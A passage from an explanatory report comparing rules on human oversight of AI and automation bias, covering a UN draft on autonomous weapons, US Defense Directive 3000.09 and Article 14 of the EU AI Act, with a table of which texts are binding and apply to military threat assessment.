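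A group of government experts at the United Nations has been negotiating a text on autonomous weapons. Kahn and colleagues quote its May 2025 draft, under which states would "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The draft is not binding, and later versions may be worded differently.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also covers training and requires new tests after changes to a system. The directive is binding inside the department, but it is internal policy rather than an act of Congress, so the department can revise it. Because it governs weapon systems, it may not cover software that only rates contacts.

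Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 also forbids anyone to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate. Separate confirmation matters because Skitka's two-person crews, who shared a display, caught no more errors than people working alone.

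The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a navy's threat-rating system would normally be exempt. A police force or private security company could be covered, depending on what its system does. The high-risk rules are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses the Act lists, such as biometric identification, and the later one is for AI built into regulated products.

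| Text | Binding? | Applies to military threat assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration (2023) | No | Yes, in states that endorse it |
| UN draft (May 2025) | No | Only to autonomous weapons |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Within the US Department of Defense | Only to weapon systems |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No, if the use is exclusively military |

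Neither the directive nor Article 14 sets a share of machine errors that operators must catch, so each organisation has to choose its own standard.
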